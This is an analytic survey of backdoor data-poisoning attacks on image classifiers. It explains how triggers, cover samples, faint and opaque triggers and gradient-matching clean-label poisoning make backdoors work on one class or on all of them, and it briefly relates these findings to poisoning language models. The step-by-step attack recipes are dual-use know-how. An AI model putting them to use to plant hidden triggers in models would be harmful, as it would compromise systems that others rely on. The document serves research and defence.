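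Attack success on the source classes was between 98.6% and 99.7% in every setting, but the "global" rate changed. This rate is the share of triggered pictures from all 43 classes that the network assigned to class 0.

| Poisoned pictures | Global rate, all from one class | Global rate, 200 from each class |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.6% | 54.6% (one class) |
| 400 | 56.7% | 69.6% (two classes) |
| 600 | 59.9% | 74.9% (three classes) |
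| 1,000 | 63.2% | 83.1% (five classes) |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 95.8% (ten classes) |

After training with 200 poisoned pictures of one kind of sign, the network classified more than half of all triggered signs as the target class. Its behavior fell between the all-to-one rule and the source-specific rule, which fit training data without cover samples equally well. Using 2,000 pictures from the same class raised the share of triggered signs classified as the target by only 12.5 percentage points. Drawing the 2,000 pictures from ten classes raised it by another 28.7 points.

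The global rate includes the source classes, so a small part of the rise in the right-hand column comes from having more of them. If all 43 classes were the same size, the false-trigger rate would be about 52% for 200 pictures from one class, 66% for 2,000 from one class, and 95% for 2,000 from ten classes.

Tang and colleagues also pasted the box onto random images that belonged to no class. Even the network trained with 200 poisoned pictures from only one class assigned 98.7% of these images to class 0, and networks with two or more source classes assigned 100% of them to it. They concluded that the network probably identifies the trigger separately from the object and uses it as an alternative channel to the target label.

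The gap between 98.7% and 54.6% qualifies that conclusion. The same network and the same box are used in both tests, but only the pictures in the 54.6% test contain a traffic sign. The sign's features raise the score of its true class, and in nearly half of the pictures the trigger does not overcome them. The trigger is therefore sufficient when nothing competes with it, but only the network with ten source classes comes close to having a trigger that works whatever else the picture shows.

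A fixed shift could produce this pattern. In the earlier example, the trigger adds 5 to the airplane score. The model then classifies a triggered picture of nothing in particular as an airplane, because no class has a high score there, but it classifies a triggered frog as an airplane only if the frog's clean lead is smaller than 5. If so, 54.6% is roughly the share of traffic signs whose lead was smaller than the trigger's boost.

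The same reasoning suggests why the number of source classes matters more than the number of pictures. With one source class, training can get the poisoned pictures right by raising the target's score, lowering the source class's score, or both. Lowering the source class's score does not help the attacker on other signs. With ten source classes, lowering all the source scores takes ten separate adjustments, while one large boost to the target's score works for all ten and carries over to the remaining signs. Adding more pictures from a class that already goes to the target 99.6% of the time does little, because they barely change the model's weights. This explanation fits Tang and colleagues' numbers, but they did not record the class scores that could confirm it.

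Two features of the experiment may exaggerate how well the trigger works alone. The table from Tang and colleagues gives no rate for the random images without the box, so it is unclear how many would have gone to class 0 anyway, though with 43 classes a default rate near 98.7% would be surprising. The target class is also unusually small. Zhu and colleagues list class 0 of GTSRB among those with less than 0.8% of the training pictures, or about 310. If Tang and colleagues numbered the classes the same way, 200 poisoned pictures made up at least 39% of everything labelled 0, and 2,000 made up at least 86%. On CIFAR-10, 100 poisoned pictures are mixed with 5,000 clean airplanes, so the trigger may be less likely to become the main sign of its label.

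The representations are consistent with a trigger that mostly, but not entirely, overrides the class. Tang and colleagues poisoned pictures from classes 3 and 5 and plotted their representations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the backdoored network, the representations of triggered pictures from the two classes overlapped too much to be completely separated in the plot.

### A model small enough to solve

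These experiments show the end of training but not how a detector forms. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, derive exactly how one forms in a model with a single trainable non-linear feature. Their data consist of two clouds of points, each with a bell-shaped spread. The source class has label +1 and is centred at μ, and the target class has label −1 and is centred at −μ. The attacker takes a share π of the source class, adds αv to each of those points and changes their labels to −1, where v is a unit vector and α is the strength of the trigger. Because the source class is half the data, the poisoning rate as defined earlier is π/2.

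The classifier is

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + b

and it predicts the source class when f is positive and the target class when f is negative. The first and last terms make an ordinary linear classifier. The middle term measures the input along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. Training chooses w, β and b to minimise the average squared difference between f and the label.

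Seddik and Seddik compare a linear case, where β is zero, with a feature-learning case, where u points along the trigger. The linear case represents a network whose internal features stay frozen during training. Their triggers are unrelated to the difference between the classes, so a clean classifier does not react to them. The formulas simplify if the clouds have unit spread in every direction and s is the length of μ.

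Without poison, training sets β to zero. The two clouds are mirror images of each other, so a squared measurement cannot tell them apart. The poison makes it useful, because poisoned points lie far out along v and all have the label −1. For small π, training gives

weight along v = −k π α

β = −k π α²

where k = (1 + 2s²) / (2(1 + s²)). A triggered point measures about α along v. The linear part therefore adds −kπα² to f, and the squared part adds −kπα⁴/2. The fourth power arises because the trigger's strength counts twice. A stronger trigger makes training give the squared feature a weight that grows as α², and it makes the feature itself respond as α² on new inputs. In the linear case both of these grow only as α. Dividing one term by the other gives α²/2, so the squared detector matters more than the linear part once the trigger is stronger than about 1.4 units of spread.

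Success depends on how far the trigger moves f below zero. In the linear case, a given success rate requires a fixed value of πα², so the strength the attacker needs scales as π^(−1/2). With the detector, it requires a fixed value of πα⁴, so the strength scales as π^(−1/4). For example, when s = 1.5, the clean classifier is 93% accurate, and the formulas for small π give the strength needed for a 50% success rate. Poisoning 1% of the source class requires a strength of about 11.8 in the linear case and 4.1 with the detector, while poisoning 0.01% requires about 118 and 12.9. Clean accuracy stays the same to first order in π, because any rise in errors on one class is offset by an equal fall on the other.

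The success rate also has a ceiling, which connects this small model with the traffic signs. With s = 1.5 and very little poison, it cannot exceed 98.5%, however strong the trigger. Training aims for a score of −1 on poisoned points, and a lower score doesn't reduce the loss, so the detector's weight shrinks as α grows. The score of a triggered point still varies with how strongly the point resembles the source class, and the 1.5% that resemble it most stay above zero. Learning the feature lets the attacker reach this ceiling with a weaker trigger but doesn't raise it.

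The analysis assumes that u points along the trigger. To check whether the result depends on this assumption, Seddik and Seddik trained u together with everything else, with s = 1.5 and π = 0.1. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger at a strength of 4 and 64% at a strength of 16, and the success rate was within 3 points of the best possible. A fixed random direction does much worse. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, its typical overlap is below 2%, but at π = 0.01 the detector becomes the easier route for the attacker only at an overlap of about 32%. Feature learning therefore produces the detector in this model.

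Their experiments support the algebra better than they support any claim about photographs, because they did not train on real images. They measured the centre and spread of pairs of classes from MNIST (the digits 3 and 8), Fashion-MNIST (pullovers and coats) and CIFAR-10 (ships and birds), then trained on 10,000 artificial points drawn from bell-shaped distributions with those measurements. The strength needed to reach success rates of 60% and 90% followed the predicted slopes, about −1/4 with the detector and −1/2 without it. For CIFAR-10 at π = 0.01 and α = 3, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 28% without it.

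The theory predicts that the two models in the MNIST pair should be equally accurate on clean data, but the model with feature learning was 97% accurate and the linear model 85%. The two models must have differed in more than the trigger detector, so the detector may not explain the whole gap in attack success. Seddik and Seddik also say that hiding the trigger along a direction where the data vary a lot makes the attack easier. Their formula implies the opposite, because the trigger's effective strength is α divided by the spread along that direction. They report that a neural network needs a smaller trigger when its features can change than when they are frozen, but they do not describe the network.

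They relate the result to a finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. Their law almost implies this, but with the same number of poisoned samples, a dataset 10,000 times larger still requires a trigger ten times stronger.

A squared feature responds the same way to a trigger and its exact opposite, such as a black square and a white one, but most image classifiers don't have to behave like this. The larger limitation is that the model has two classes and no cover samples. With two classes, the all-to-one and source-specific rules are the same, because there is no third class on which the trigger could have a different effect. The analysis explains how a trigger detector forms and why it forms easily, but not whether the detector works alone or only on the source class.

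### Which part of a network learns it first

If the trigger is simple enough to work alone, a small network that can't distinguish the classes well should still be able to learn it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a side branch to a 16-layer classifier. Two convolutional blocks in the branch connect the picture directly to the final layer. They include an *attention* step, which multiplies the activations by a learned map of the picture so that some regions count more than others. The combined network averages the class probabilities of the main network and the side branch. Zhu and colleagues trained it from scratch for five epochs (passes through the training set) on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and measured each part separately.

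Under all five attacks in this test, the side branch had a higher attack success rate than the main network in early training, and the main network was more accurate on clean pictures. After one epoch with a plain patch trigger, most poisoned pictures formed a tight cluster in the side branch's features, while clean pictures were scattered. In the main network, clean pictures clustered by class and poisoned ones were spread out, often near their true classes.

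Zhu and colleagues then tracked the gradients on the class scores of the main network and the side branch across eight attacks. At the start of training, these gradients were almost equal in size and direction. Within a few epochs, the gradients from poisoned pictures were over 20 times larger in the side branch than in the main network for the plain patch, and over 1,000 times larger for two other attacks. For clean pictures, the ratio stayed close to one. They attribute the difference to the poisoned pictures' gradients, which are nearly identical and add up, and to the side branch's simplicity and attention step.

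Part of the effect arises because the network averages the probabilities from its two parts, which trains each part in proportion to the probability it already gives the correct label. A part that gets slightly ahead on the triggered pictures then receives most of the further training on them. An ordinary network does not combine its layers this way, so the ratio of 1,000 overstates how much its early layers would dominate the learning of a trigger. The side branch's initial lead is still informative, because the two parts started level.

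The side branch's lead is also temporary. In ordinary training with both branches, the main network eventually learns the backdoor too, with success rates of 99.9% for the plain patch and 98.5% for a pattern blended over the whole picture. Zhu and colleagues prevent this by adding four loss terms that push the two parts towards different features and predictions. As a defence, they discard the side branch after training and keep the main network. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate from 93% to 0.4%. By the end of training, the side branch classified only about 10% of clean pictures correctly, which is chance level for ten classes, but it sent 100% of triggered pictures to the target class. The added loss terms drive down its clean accuracy, so ordinary training would not produce the same division. The result still shows that part of a network can carry a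 complete all-to-one backdoor with almost no ability to recognise the classes.

Pre-training also affects how separately a network learns the trigger. Zhu and colleagues plotted the features for a patch attack on a network already trained on ImageNet and on one that started from random weights. The poisoned pictures gathered in a fairly isolated region in the pre-trained network but mixed with the clean ones in the other. A network that starts from random weights has to learn the class features and the trigger together, so the separation is less tidy than in a pre-trained network, which can add the trigger to good class features it already has.

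All ten attacks use one fixed target class, class 0 on CIFAR-10 and class 1 on GTSRB, and the default poisoning rate is 10%. Six of them change the labels of the poisoned pictures: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, Dynamic, DataFree and DUBA. The other four, SIG, CL, Narcissus and PCBA, are *clean-label* attacks, which add the trigger to pictures already in the target class and keep their labels. None is source-specific or all-to-all. A side branch that guesses at chance level could not carry an all-to-all backdoor, because it would have to recognise the input's class to choose the label.

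WaNet and Dynamic come closest to testing a trigger that is not enough by itself. WaNet warps the picture slightly, and Dynamic generates a different trigger for each picture. Both also add pictures that carry a trigger but keep their correct labels, amounting to 20% of the training set for WaNet and 10% for Dynamic. These resemble cover samples, but they are meant to make the network respond only to the right trigger, not to a particular class. The defence kept the plain patch's success rate at 0% with one, two or three blocks in the side branch, and also without attention. Against WaNet and Dynamic, only the two-block version with attention worked, leaving success rates of 1.3% and 1.1%. Every other version left between 65% and 88%. The correctly labelled pictures may not fully explain the difference, because the WaNet and Dynamic triggers are also more complex than a patch.

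## How a source-specific trigger comes to depend on the source class

If an attacker poisons only cat images, the white square can also trigger the backdoor on other classes. Tang and colleagues saw similar leakage on traffic signs. Cover samples, such as triggered frogs that keep the label "frog", help confine the backdoor to cats because a feature that responds to the trigger regardless of class gives the wrong answer on them.

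### What a cover sample does to the weights

Suppose there are 100 poisoned cats and 50 cover samples from the other classes, and the network has already learned a strong standalone trigger feature. It gives every triggered picture a probability of 0.9 for airplane, and each cover sample a probability of 0.1 for its true class. As before, one entry of the representation detects the square, and a weight connects that entry to the airplane score.

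Each of the 100 poisoned cats raises that weight in proportion to 0.1, the part of the label the model has not yet fitted, for a total of 10. Each of the 50 cover samples lowers it in proportion to 0.9, for a total of 45. The weight falls even though there are twice as many poisoned cats as cover samples, so a few cover samples can undo a lot of leakage.

Suppose another entry is 1 only when the square and the features of a cat are both present. The poisoned cats also raise this entry's airplane weight by 10. The cover samples don't change that weight, because the entry is 0 on all of them. Training therefore shifts the trigger's influence from the entry that needs only the square to the entry that also needs the features of a cat.

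Training can also satisfy both sets of pictures in a simpler way. The poisoned cats lower the weight from the square's entry to the *cat* score, because "cat" is now the wrong label for them. No picture raises this weight, because no triggered picture has the label "cat". The network can therefore learn to shift the scores by a fixed amount whenever the square is present. This is enough for a source-specific rule and needs no unit that detects the combination of square and cat. Success rates and false-trigger rates alone can't show which of the two solutions a network has learned.

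When training settles, the upward and downward changes to the airplane weight of the square's entry have to cancel:

poisoned samples × average shortfall = cover samples × average airplane probability

Here the shortfall is one minus the airplane probability on a poisoned sample, and the right-hand side uses the airplane probability on cover samples. With 20 poisoned samples for each cover sample, an average shortfall of 1% allows an average airplane probability of 20% on the cover samples. With two poisoned samples for each cover sample, the same shortfall allows only 2%. The equation ignores any penalty on large weights and applies only to training pictures. A large network can bring both sides to zero on those pictures and still predict airplane for new pictures from non-source classes that carry the trigger.

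### A few dozen cover samples on traffic signs

Tang and colleagues measured the effect in 2019 on GTSRB, with one source class. They kept the poisoned samples at 2% of the training set (about 800 pictures) and raised the cover samples from 0.1% to 1% (about 40 to 400 pictures).

| Cover samples, share of training set | Attack success | Triggered pictures of other classes misclassified | Accuracy on clean pictures |
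|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% | 96.0% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% | 96.6% |
| 0.8% | 97.2% | 4.7% | 96.7% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 96.5% |

The attack success rate stayed between 96.3% and 98.0% across the ten settings, with no trend as cover samples were added. In the same paper's runs with one source class and no cover samples, it was 99.4% to 99.7%, so confining the trigger lowered success by about two points. The main drawbacks for the attacker were that some false triggering remained and that more triggered pictures were needed. At the 1% setting, the training set contains 1.5 times as many triggered pictures as poisoned samples.

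Most of the reduction in the trigger's effect on other classes came from the first 40 or so cover samples. A network trained on 1,000 poisoned pictures of one sign and no cover samples classified 63% of all triggered signs as the target class. With 800 poisoned pictures and about 40 cover samples, the error on other classes was 12.1%. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because the 63% includes the source and target classes, but the drop is far too large for that to explain.

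The error then levels off at about 4.7%, and much of this error may have nothing to do with the trigger. Tang and colleagues describe the figure as the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the network misclassifies, which seems to include any wrong label. If so, the trigger may account for only about one percentage point, because the network mislabels about 3.5% of clean pictures anyway.

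The restriction may carry over to classes without cover samples. In their tests of defences, Tang and colleagues took 400 cover samples from two classes. If they chose cover samples the same way for the series above, the network learned from two kinds of sign to ignore the trigger on about 39 others. That would fit a network that learned to respond to the trigger and source sign together better than one that learned a list of classes on which to ignore the trigger.

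The attack used 800 poisoned pictures of a single sign, though, which is close to the size of an average GTSRB class (about 912 training pictures). Its 97% success rate is therefore little evidence of how well it would work with 50 poisoned pictures.

Papers also differ in how they count the share of the training set that the attacker modifies. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which calls a similar recipe a "mixed label" attack, gives separate rates for relabelled and correctly labelled triggered pictures, and adds them to get an overall rate. By that count, the attacker in the last row of the table modifies 3% of the training set, not 2%.

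### Why cover samples need little extra learning

The attack's success held up even though 400 pictures were used to train the network to ignore the same trigger, partly because the two sets of pictures don't contradict each other. Poisoning makes the combination of cat features and the square evidence for "airplane". Ordinary training has already made frog features evidence for "frog", so the network has most of what it needs to classify a triggered frog correctly. Unless the square has become strong enough evidence for "airplane" to outweigh the frog features, the network can fit the picture by treating the square as noise.

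Cover samples may teach a network only to ignore a trigger on the wrong class. Suppose an attacker plants two triggers with the target "airplane", a square that should work only on cats and a circle that should work only on dogs. To stop the circle from working on cats, the attacker adds cover samples of cats with the circle, labeled "cat". The network already labels cats correctly, so it can fit these samples by ignoring the circle on cats. If a cat then carries both the square and the circle, the network will probably still label it "airplane", because the square on a cat is evidence for "airplane" and nothing in training has made the circle count against that label.

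If the attacker wants the circle to cancel the square, the training set needs cats that carry both shapes and have the label "cat". The network can't fit those pictures by ignoring the circle, because the same cat with only the square has the label "airplane", so it has to learn something new about the combination. The effect of a cover sample depends on whether the network would get it wrong at that moment in training. Early on, when the trigger leaks to every class, cover samples have large errors and a large effect. Once the leakage has gone, they add almost nothing to the loss, which is consistent with the flat success rates on traffic signs and with the levelling off after about 0.6%.

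This explanation depends on the network reusing the features it already has when they are sufficient. Training tends to produce that reuse but doesn't guarantee it, so the explanation is not a proof.

### When success and false triggering do trade off

*CASSOCK* (2022) judged ordinary source-specific attacks much less favorably. It reimplemented one as a baseline, with one source class, one target and the same small square on both poisoned and cover samples. For each of three datasets, it averaged six runs with randomly chosen pairs of classes. It also included a case study on LFW, a collection of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. In *CASSOCK*'s own version of the attack, the poisoned samples carry a faint, partly transparent trigger and the cover samples carry an opaque one. The attacker uses the opaque trigger at test time.

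| Dataset | Success, same trigger | False triggers, same trigger | Success, faint and opaque | False triggers, faint and opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.2% | 5.6% | 99.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 13.7% | 95.3% | 1.5% |
| GTSRB | 93.4% | 15.1% | 95.9% | 2.3% |
| LFW (faces) | 48.7% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the baseline attack succeeds over 90% of the time, but it also works on roughly one in seven pictures that carry the trigger and come from non-source classes. On faces, where the researchers held false triggers at zero, it succeeds less than half the time. On digits, the trade-off between success and false triggers is tolerable. The claim that ordinary attacks can't combine high success with low false triggering is therefore fair for photographs and faces but somewhat too strong for digits.

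It is also hard to reconcile with the 2019 results, since Tang and colleagues got 98.0% and 4.7% on the same traffic signs. The most likely reason is the amount of poison. The *CASSOCK* baseline poisons 5% of the pictures in the source class, which on GTSRB is about 46 pictures for an average-sized class, compared with 800 in the 2019 work. The description of the cover samples is ambiguous. In one passage they are equal in number to the poisoned samples, but the algorithm takes 5% of all the non-source pictures. If the numbers were equal, the baseline had about 46 cover samples on GTSRB and leaked 15.1%, which is close to the 12.1% that Tang and colleagues measured with about 40. The two groups also used different networks, so this match may be a coincidence.

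Further runs on CIFAR-10 show the trade-off between attack success and false triggers. With cover samples fixed at 10% of their classes, raising the poisoned proportion from 10% to 60% increased both. With the poisoned proportion fixed at 10%, raising the cover proportion from 10% to 60% lowered both. One would expect this if much of the trigger's effect is shared between classes.

Adding source classes increased both the attack's success rate and its false-trigger rate on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The researchers suggest that the network then learns more behaviour that works for any class, which agrees with what happened when Tang and colleagues poisoned ten kinds of sign. Replacing an eight-layer network with a 50-layer one raised success slightly and reduced false triggers, so the trade-off between the two rates doesn't depend only on the data.

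### Why a faint trigger helps

*CASSOCK* explains the dependence on the source class by the network's sensitivity to the trigger. In this account, a network that has learned to react to a faint trigger on the source class reacts even more strongly to an opaque one, while training on opaque triggers in other classes, with their labels unchanged, keeps the network insensitive to them there.

The weight updates give a more specific reason. The change that a picture makes to a weight is proportional to the picture's error multiplied by the strength of the entry that feeds the weight. Suppose the poisoned cats carry a faint square, which gives an entry of 0.5, and the cover samples carry an opaque one, which gives an entry of 1. In the earlier example, each poisoned cat now raises the entry's airplane weight by 0.05 instead of 0.1, while each cover sample still lowers it by 0.9. The poisoned side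 of the balance equation halves, so the same shortfall on the poisoned cats allows only half as much leakage to the cover samples. At test time the attacker uses the opaque square, which doubles the entry on cats. A cat that was barely classified as an airplane in training is now classified as one by a wider margin.

The attacker has made training harder than the real test for the source class and left it as hard as the test for the other classes. An attacker who can only supply data can do this because it doesn't change the training procedure.

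Every poisoned sample has a faint square and every cover sample has an opaque one, so a network could fit all the triggered images without making the trigger's effect depend on class, by predicting "airplane" if the square is faint and the true class otherwise. Under that rule, an opaque square would not change the prediction for a cat at test time, so the measured success of 95.3% on CIFAR-10 rules it out as the main thing the network learned. ReLU units can form a detector that responds to weak squares and switches off for strong ones, but it is more complicated than one whose response grows with the square's strength, and training seems to have produced the simpler one.

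The same method worked with other triggers on CIFAR-10. With a slight warping of the picture, weak in poisoned samples and strong in cover samples, the success rate was 94.7% and the false-trigger rate was 2.9%. With a simulated reflection, the rates were 92.5% and 5.6%. These triggers have no equal-strength baseline, but both had much lower false-trigger rates than the plain square did at equal strength.

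A second version of the attack builds the trigger from parts of pictures that the network strongly associates with the target class. It reached 93.5% success and 2.7% false triggering on CIFAR-10. A trigger made of target features blurs the boundary between the source and target classes, so the attacker must add a term to the training loss that keeps them apart. This version therefore requires an attacker who controls the training.

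### Faces, where cover samples are expensive

The clearest case of cover samples reducing success comes from face recognition. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) exploits the fact that training software shrinks pictures before using them. The attack alters photographs of the target person so that, once shrunk, each becomes a photograph of the source person wearing sunglasses. Someone checking the data sees a correctly labelled face, but the network trains on the source person in sunglasses, labelled as the target. The cover samples need no disguise, because they are correctly labelled photographs of other people in sunglasses.

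The experiment used a subset of PubFig with 60 people and 4,921 training images. It used 50 poisoned samples from one person and a varying number of cover samples from others.

| Cover samples | Poisoned samples per cover sample | Attack success | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 2.5 | 84.2% | 1.1% |
| 30 | 1.7 | 80.1% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 1 | 75.8% | 0.6% |

Going from 10 to 50 cover samples lowered attack success by 21 points and false triggering by only about one point. In the traffic-sign series, by contrast, extra cover samples did not measurably lower success. The ratio of poisoned to cover samples can't fully explain the difference, because two poisoned samples per cover sample gave 98.0% success on traffic signs, while 2.5 per cover sample gave 84.2% here.

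The face attack differs from the traffic-sign attack in several ways. It uses 50 poisoned samples instead of 800, so each cover sample may have more effect. Sunglasses hide the eyes, which the network needs to recognise the source person, so a rule like "this person and sunglasses" is hard to apply accurately. PubFig also has only 1,202 test pictures, about 20 per person. If the success rate is measured on those, one picture changes it by about five percentage points in a single run, so the smaller steps in the table could be noise. The fall from 97% to 76% is probably too large to be noise.

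The false-trigger rate was already 1.7% with 10 cover samples, too few to include all 58 people who are neither source nor target. Either the network generalised the restriction from a few people, or the trigger rarely worked on non-source people even without cover samples. A run with no cover samples would distinguish these explanations, but the series starts at 10.

### A recent result on a harder task

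The difficulty persists. In their September 2026 work on event cameras, which used delays as triggers, Miah and colleagues also tried a source-specific attack with three source classes on a version of CIFAR-10 recorded by such a camera. They attacked a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in short pulses, and their three triggers change the timing or rate of the recorded events.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy, all classes | Clean accuracy, source classes | Attack success | False-trigger rate |
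|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 67.1% | 49.7% | 83.7% | 28.0% |
| Event rate | 68.2% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 41.3% |
| Jitter | 67.4% | 51.7% | 80.7% | 26.8% |

Miah and colleagues conclude that their training approach needs further changes before it works well in this setting. This may be partly because the network correctly classifies only about half of the clean pictures from the source classes, while the trigger works on about 80% of the pictures from those classes. So on at least 25% to 34% of the source pictures, depending on the trigger, the network gets the clean picture wrong but still gives the attacker's label when the trigger is there. Some of those mistakes may be confusions among the three source classes, which do not harm the attack. The rest are pictures that the network mistakes for some other class, and a trigger that works on them is likely to work on pictures that really do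 belong to other classes.

If that reading is right, a source-specific backdoor's selectivity is limited by how well the classifier recognises the source class. The three classes, three triggers and one dataset here aren't enough to establish this, but backdoors on traffic signs, which networks recognise well, and on these recordings, which they don't, do fall at opposite ends of the range of selectivity.

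### One source class against many

An older comparison seems at first to show that attacks from a single source class succeed less often in general. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) replaced 10% of the pictures in the target class with triggered pictures from elsewhere. The replacements came from a single source class in the "one-to-one" condition and from all the other classes in the "many-to-one" condition, with the same number of replacements in both. They added no cover samples. The trigger was a black square on Flowers, a dataset of five kinds of flower, and a faint wave pattern over the whole picture on CIFAR-10.

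| Network | Dataset | Success, one source class | Success, all other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Flowers | 54% | 72% |
| NasNet | Flowers | 37% | 71% |
| NasNet-Mobile | Flowers | 13% | 35% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 58% | 97% |
| NasNet | CIFAR-10 | 27% | 73% |
| NasNet-Mobile | CIFAR-10 | 40% | 85% |

Accuracy on clean images barely differed between the conditions. Truong and colleagues suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears in images from many classes that are all mapped to the same target class.

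The paper describes a single test set of triggered pictures from every class except the target. If both conditions used this set, the one-source success rate mostly measures how often the trigger works on classes the attacker never poisoned. It is then close to a leakage rate, and the 58% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 means that the trigger worked on more than half of the test pictures, not that it failed on 42% of the pictures it was meant to work on. The same happened with traffic signs, where poisoning more classes spread the trigger further but barely changed success on the poisoned classes.

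If Truong and colleagues instead tested only the source class in the one-source condition, their numbers conflict with those of Tang and colleagues, and the difference would have to come from the fainter trigger or the pre-trained networks. I think the leakage reading is more likely, but the description is consistent with both.

### Source-class features without relabelling

These attacks all get their class dependence from labels. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can leave every label correct and encode the source class in the pixels instead. The researchers photographed ten volunteers with and without seven accessories, such as sunglasses and a fake beard, and aimed to make a face classifier label one chosen person as another whenever the first wore the accessory.

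The most effective of their methods, gradient matching, works in three steps:

1. The attacker trains a network of the same type as the victim's and computes the gradient that would teach it to label the source person in sunglasses as the target person.
2. The attacker takes ordinary photographs of the target person, without sunglasses, and adjusts their pixels slightly until training on them would produce a gradient in nearly the same direction.
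3. The altered photographs go into the training set under the target person's correct name.

With 10% of the target person's pictures altered and each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a scale of 255, the attack succeeded on 97.8% to 100% of triggered pictures for all five pairs of people tested. When the limit was 8 instead of 16, success ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the pair.

A simpler attack shows why the poisoned training pictures have to include the source class. Dao and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of the target person wearing the sunglasses. These teach the network to associate sunglasses with the target, but nothing about the source person. For four of the five source-target pairs, the attack succeeded on none of the triggered pictures. For the fifth, it succeeded on 81.5%, which Dao and colleagues attribute to the resemblance between the target person's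 own eyeglasses and the trigger. Even with no trigger pictures in the training set, the network classified 26% of that pair's triggered source pictures as the target.

They then tested whether the altered pixels contain features of the source person. They removed every photograph of that person from the training set, relabelled the altered target photographs with the source person's name and trained a new network from scratch. It correctly identified 75% of the real photographs of the source person and gave that name to none of 200 random faces from another collection. They allowed pixel changes of up to 32 here, twice the largest limit in the main experiments, so the features in the ordinary attack are probably weaker.

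The choice of source person matters too. For one fixed target, the attack succeeded 99.0% of the time with a source person whom a clean network recognised poorly in the accessory, and 86.8% with one whom it recognised easily. The trigger has less to overcome when the accessory hides the source person's features. The attack was much weaker on animals, succeeding between 10% and 36% of the time under the strongest settings with a tennis ball as the trigger and cats as the source class. Dao and colleagues suggest that a ball is too minor a feature to outweigh a cat, whereas sunglasses cover the part of a face that matters most.

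Even when the pixel changes carry source features, the trigger can still work on people outside the source class. In two tests, other people wearing the accessory were classified as the target 12.5% of the time with the fake beard and 13.9% with the sunglasses. Dao and colleagues added "repel" terms to the loss that shapes the pixel changes, which penalise changes that would move these people towards the target class. The false-trigger rate fell to 3.9% and 2.5%, while success stayed at 98.7% and 97.5%. The repel terms serve the same purpose as cover samples without adding triggered pictures to the training set, but the attacker needs photographs of other people wearing the accessory to compute them.

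## How an all-to-all trigger comes to depend on every class

A network can fit a cover sample by ignoring the white square, but it cannot fit any triggered picture that way under the cyclic all-to-all rule, because the rule changes the label of every triggered picture.

### Ten pairs that share one trigger

*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) decomposes an all-to-all backdoor into source-specific backdoors, one for each pair of source and target classes. On CIFAR-10, this gives ten backdoors, and the poisoned samples of each pair act as cover samples for the other nine. For example, a triggered frog labelled "horse" weakens a link from the square trigger to "deer" just as a triggered frog labelled "frog" would.

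Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned samples, ten per pair, and the untrained network gives every class a probability of 0.1. One entry of the representation detects the square. The ten triggered cats raise the weight from this entry to the deer score by 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the other 90 triggered pictures lower it by 90 × 0.1 = 9. These changes cancel, as they do for every other class. Under the all-to-one rule, the same 100 pictures would have raised the airplane weight by 90. So at the start of training, the square gains no influence by itself. It can gain influence only through entries that respond to the square and a class together, and these need class features the network hasn't learned yet.

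Leakage, which Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage", also harms the attack more than in a source-specific backdoor, where it only raises the false-trigger rate. Under the all-to-all rule, a triggered dog that leaks into the cat pair is classified as a deer instead of a frog, which counts as a failure. A high success rate shows that the class made a difference, because a network that used only the square could succeed on at most 10% of a balanced test set.

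The ten pairs describe the rule but not how a network follows it. The network could have a separate detector for each pair or, as Gu and colleagues imagined, one detector that switches it to a copy of the classifier with labels shifted by one. Both designs require information about the class of the triggered picture.

### When the network mistakes a cat for a dog

In the two-step account by Wang and colleagues, the network recognises which group a picture belongs to and then outputs that group's target. In an all-to-all backdoor each group is a single class, and they argue that the network recognises the class of a triggered picture much as it does for a clean one. If so, it will also make much the same mistakes, and after each mistake the second step will output the wrong class's target. The table gives the example of a triggered picture of a cat, whose target is deer.

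| Class the network recognises | Square detected | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | yes | deer | success |
| Dog | yes | frog | failure |
| Bird | yes | cat | failure |
| Cat | no | cat | failure |
| Deer | no | deer | success by luck |

In the second row, the trigger has worked and the network has applied the rule correctly, but to the wrong class. The third row looks as if the trigger had done nothing, although both steps ran. Lucky successes are rare, because they need two errors at once. Leaving them out,

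success ≈ (share of triggered pictures whose class is recognised) × (share on which the square is detected)

A white square carries no information about whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, so the network should not recognize the original class of a triggered picture more often than it recognizes the class of a clean one. Accuracy on clean pictures therefore roughly limits all-to-all success, however many poisoned samples the attacker adds. This limit doesn't apply to an all-to-one backdoor, because the network can misclassify the cat and still output "airplane".

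Larger groups raise the maximum attack success rate because the attack fails only when the network mistakes an input for a class in another group. In the X = 2 mapping from the earlier table, cats, dogs and frogs all become trucks, so a triggered cat that the network mistakes for a dog still gets the attacker's label.

### Attacks from 2017 to 2024

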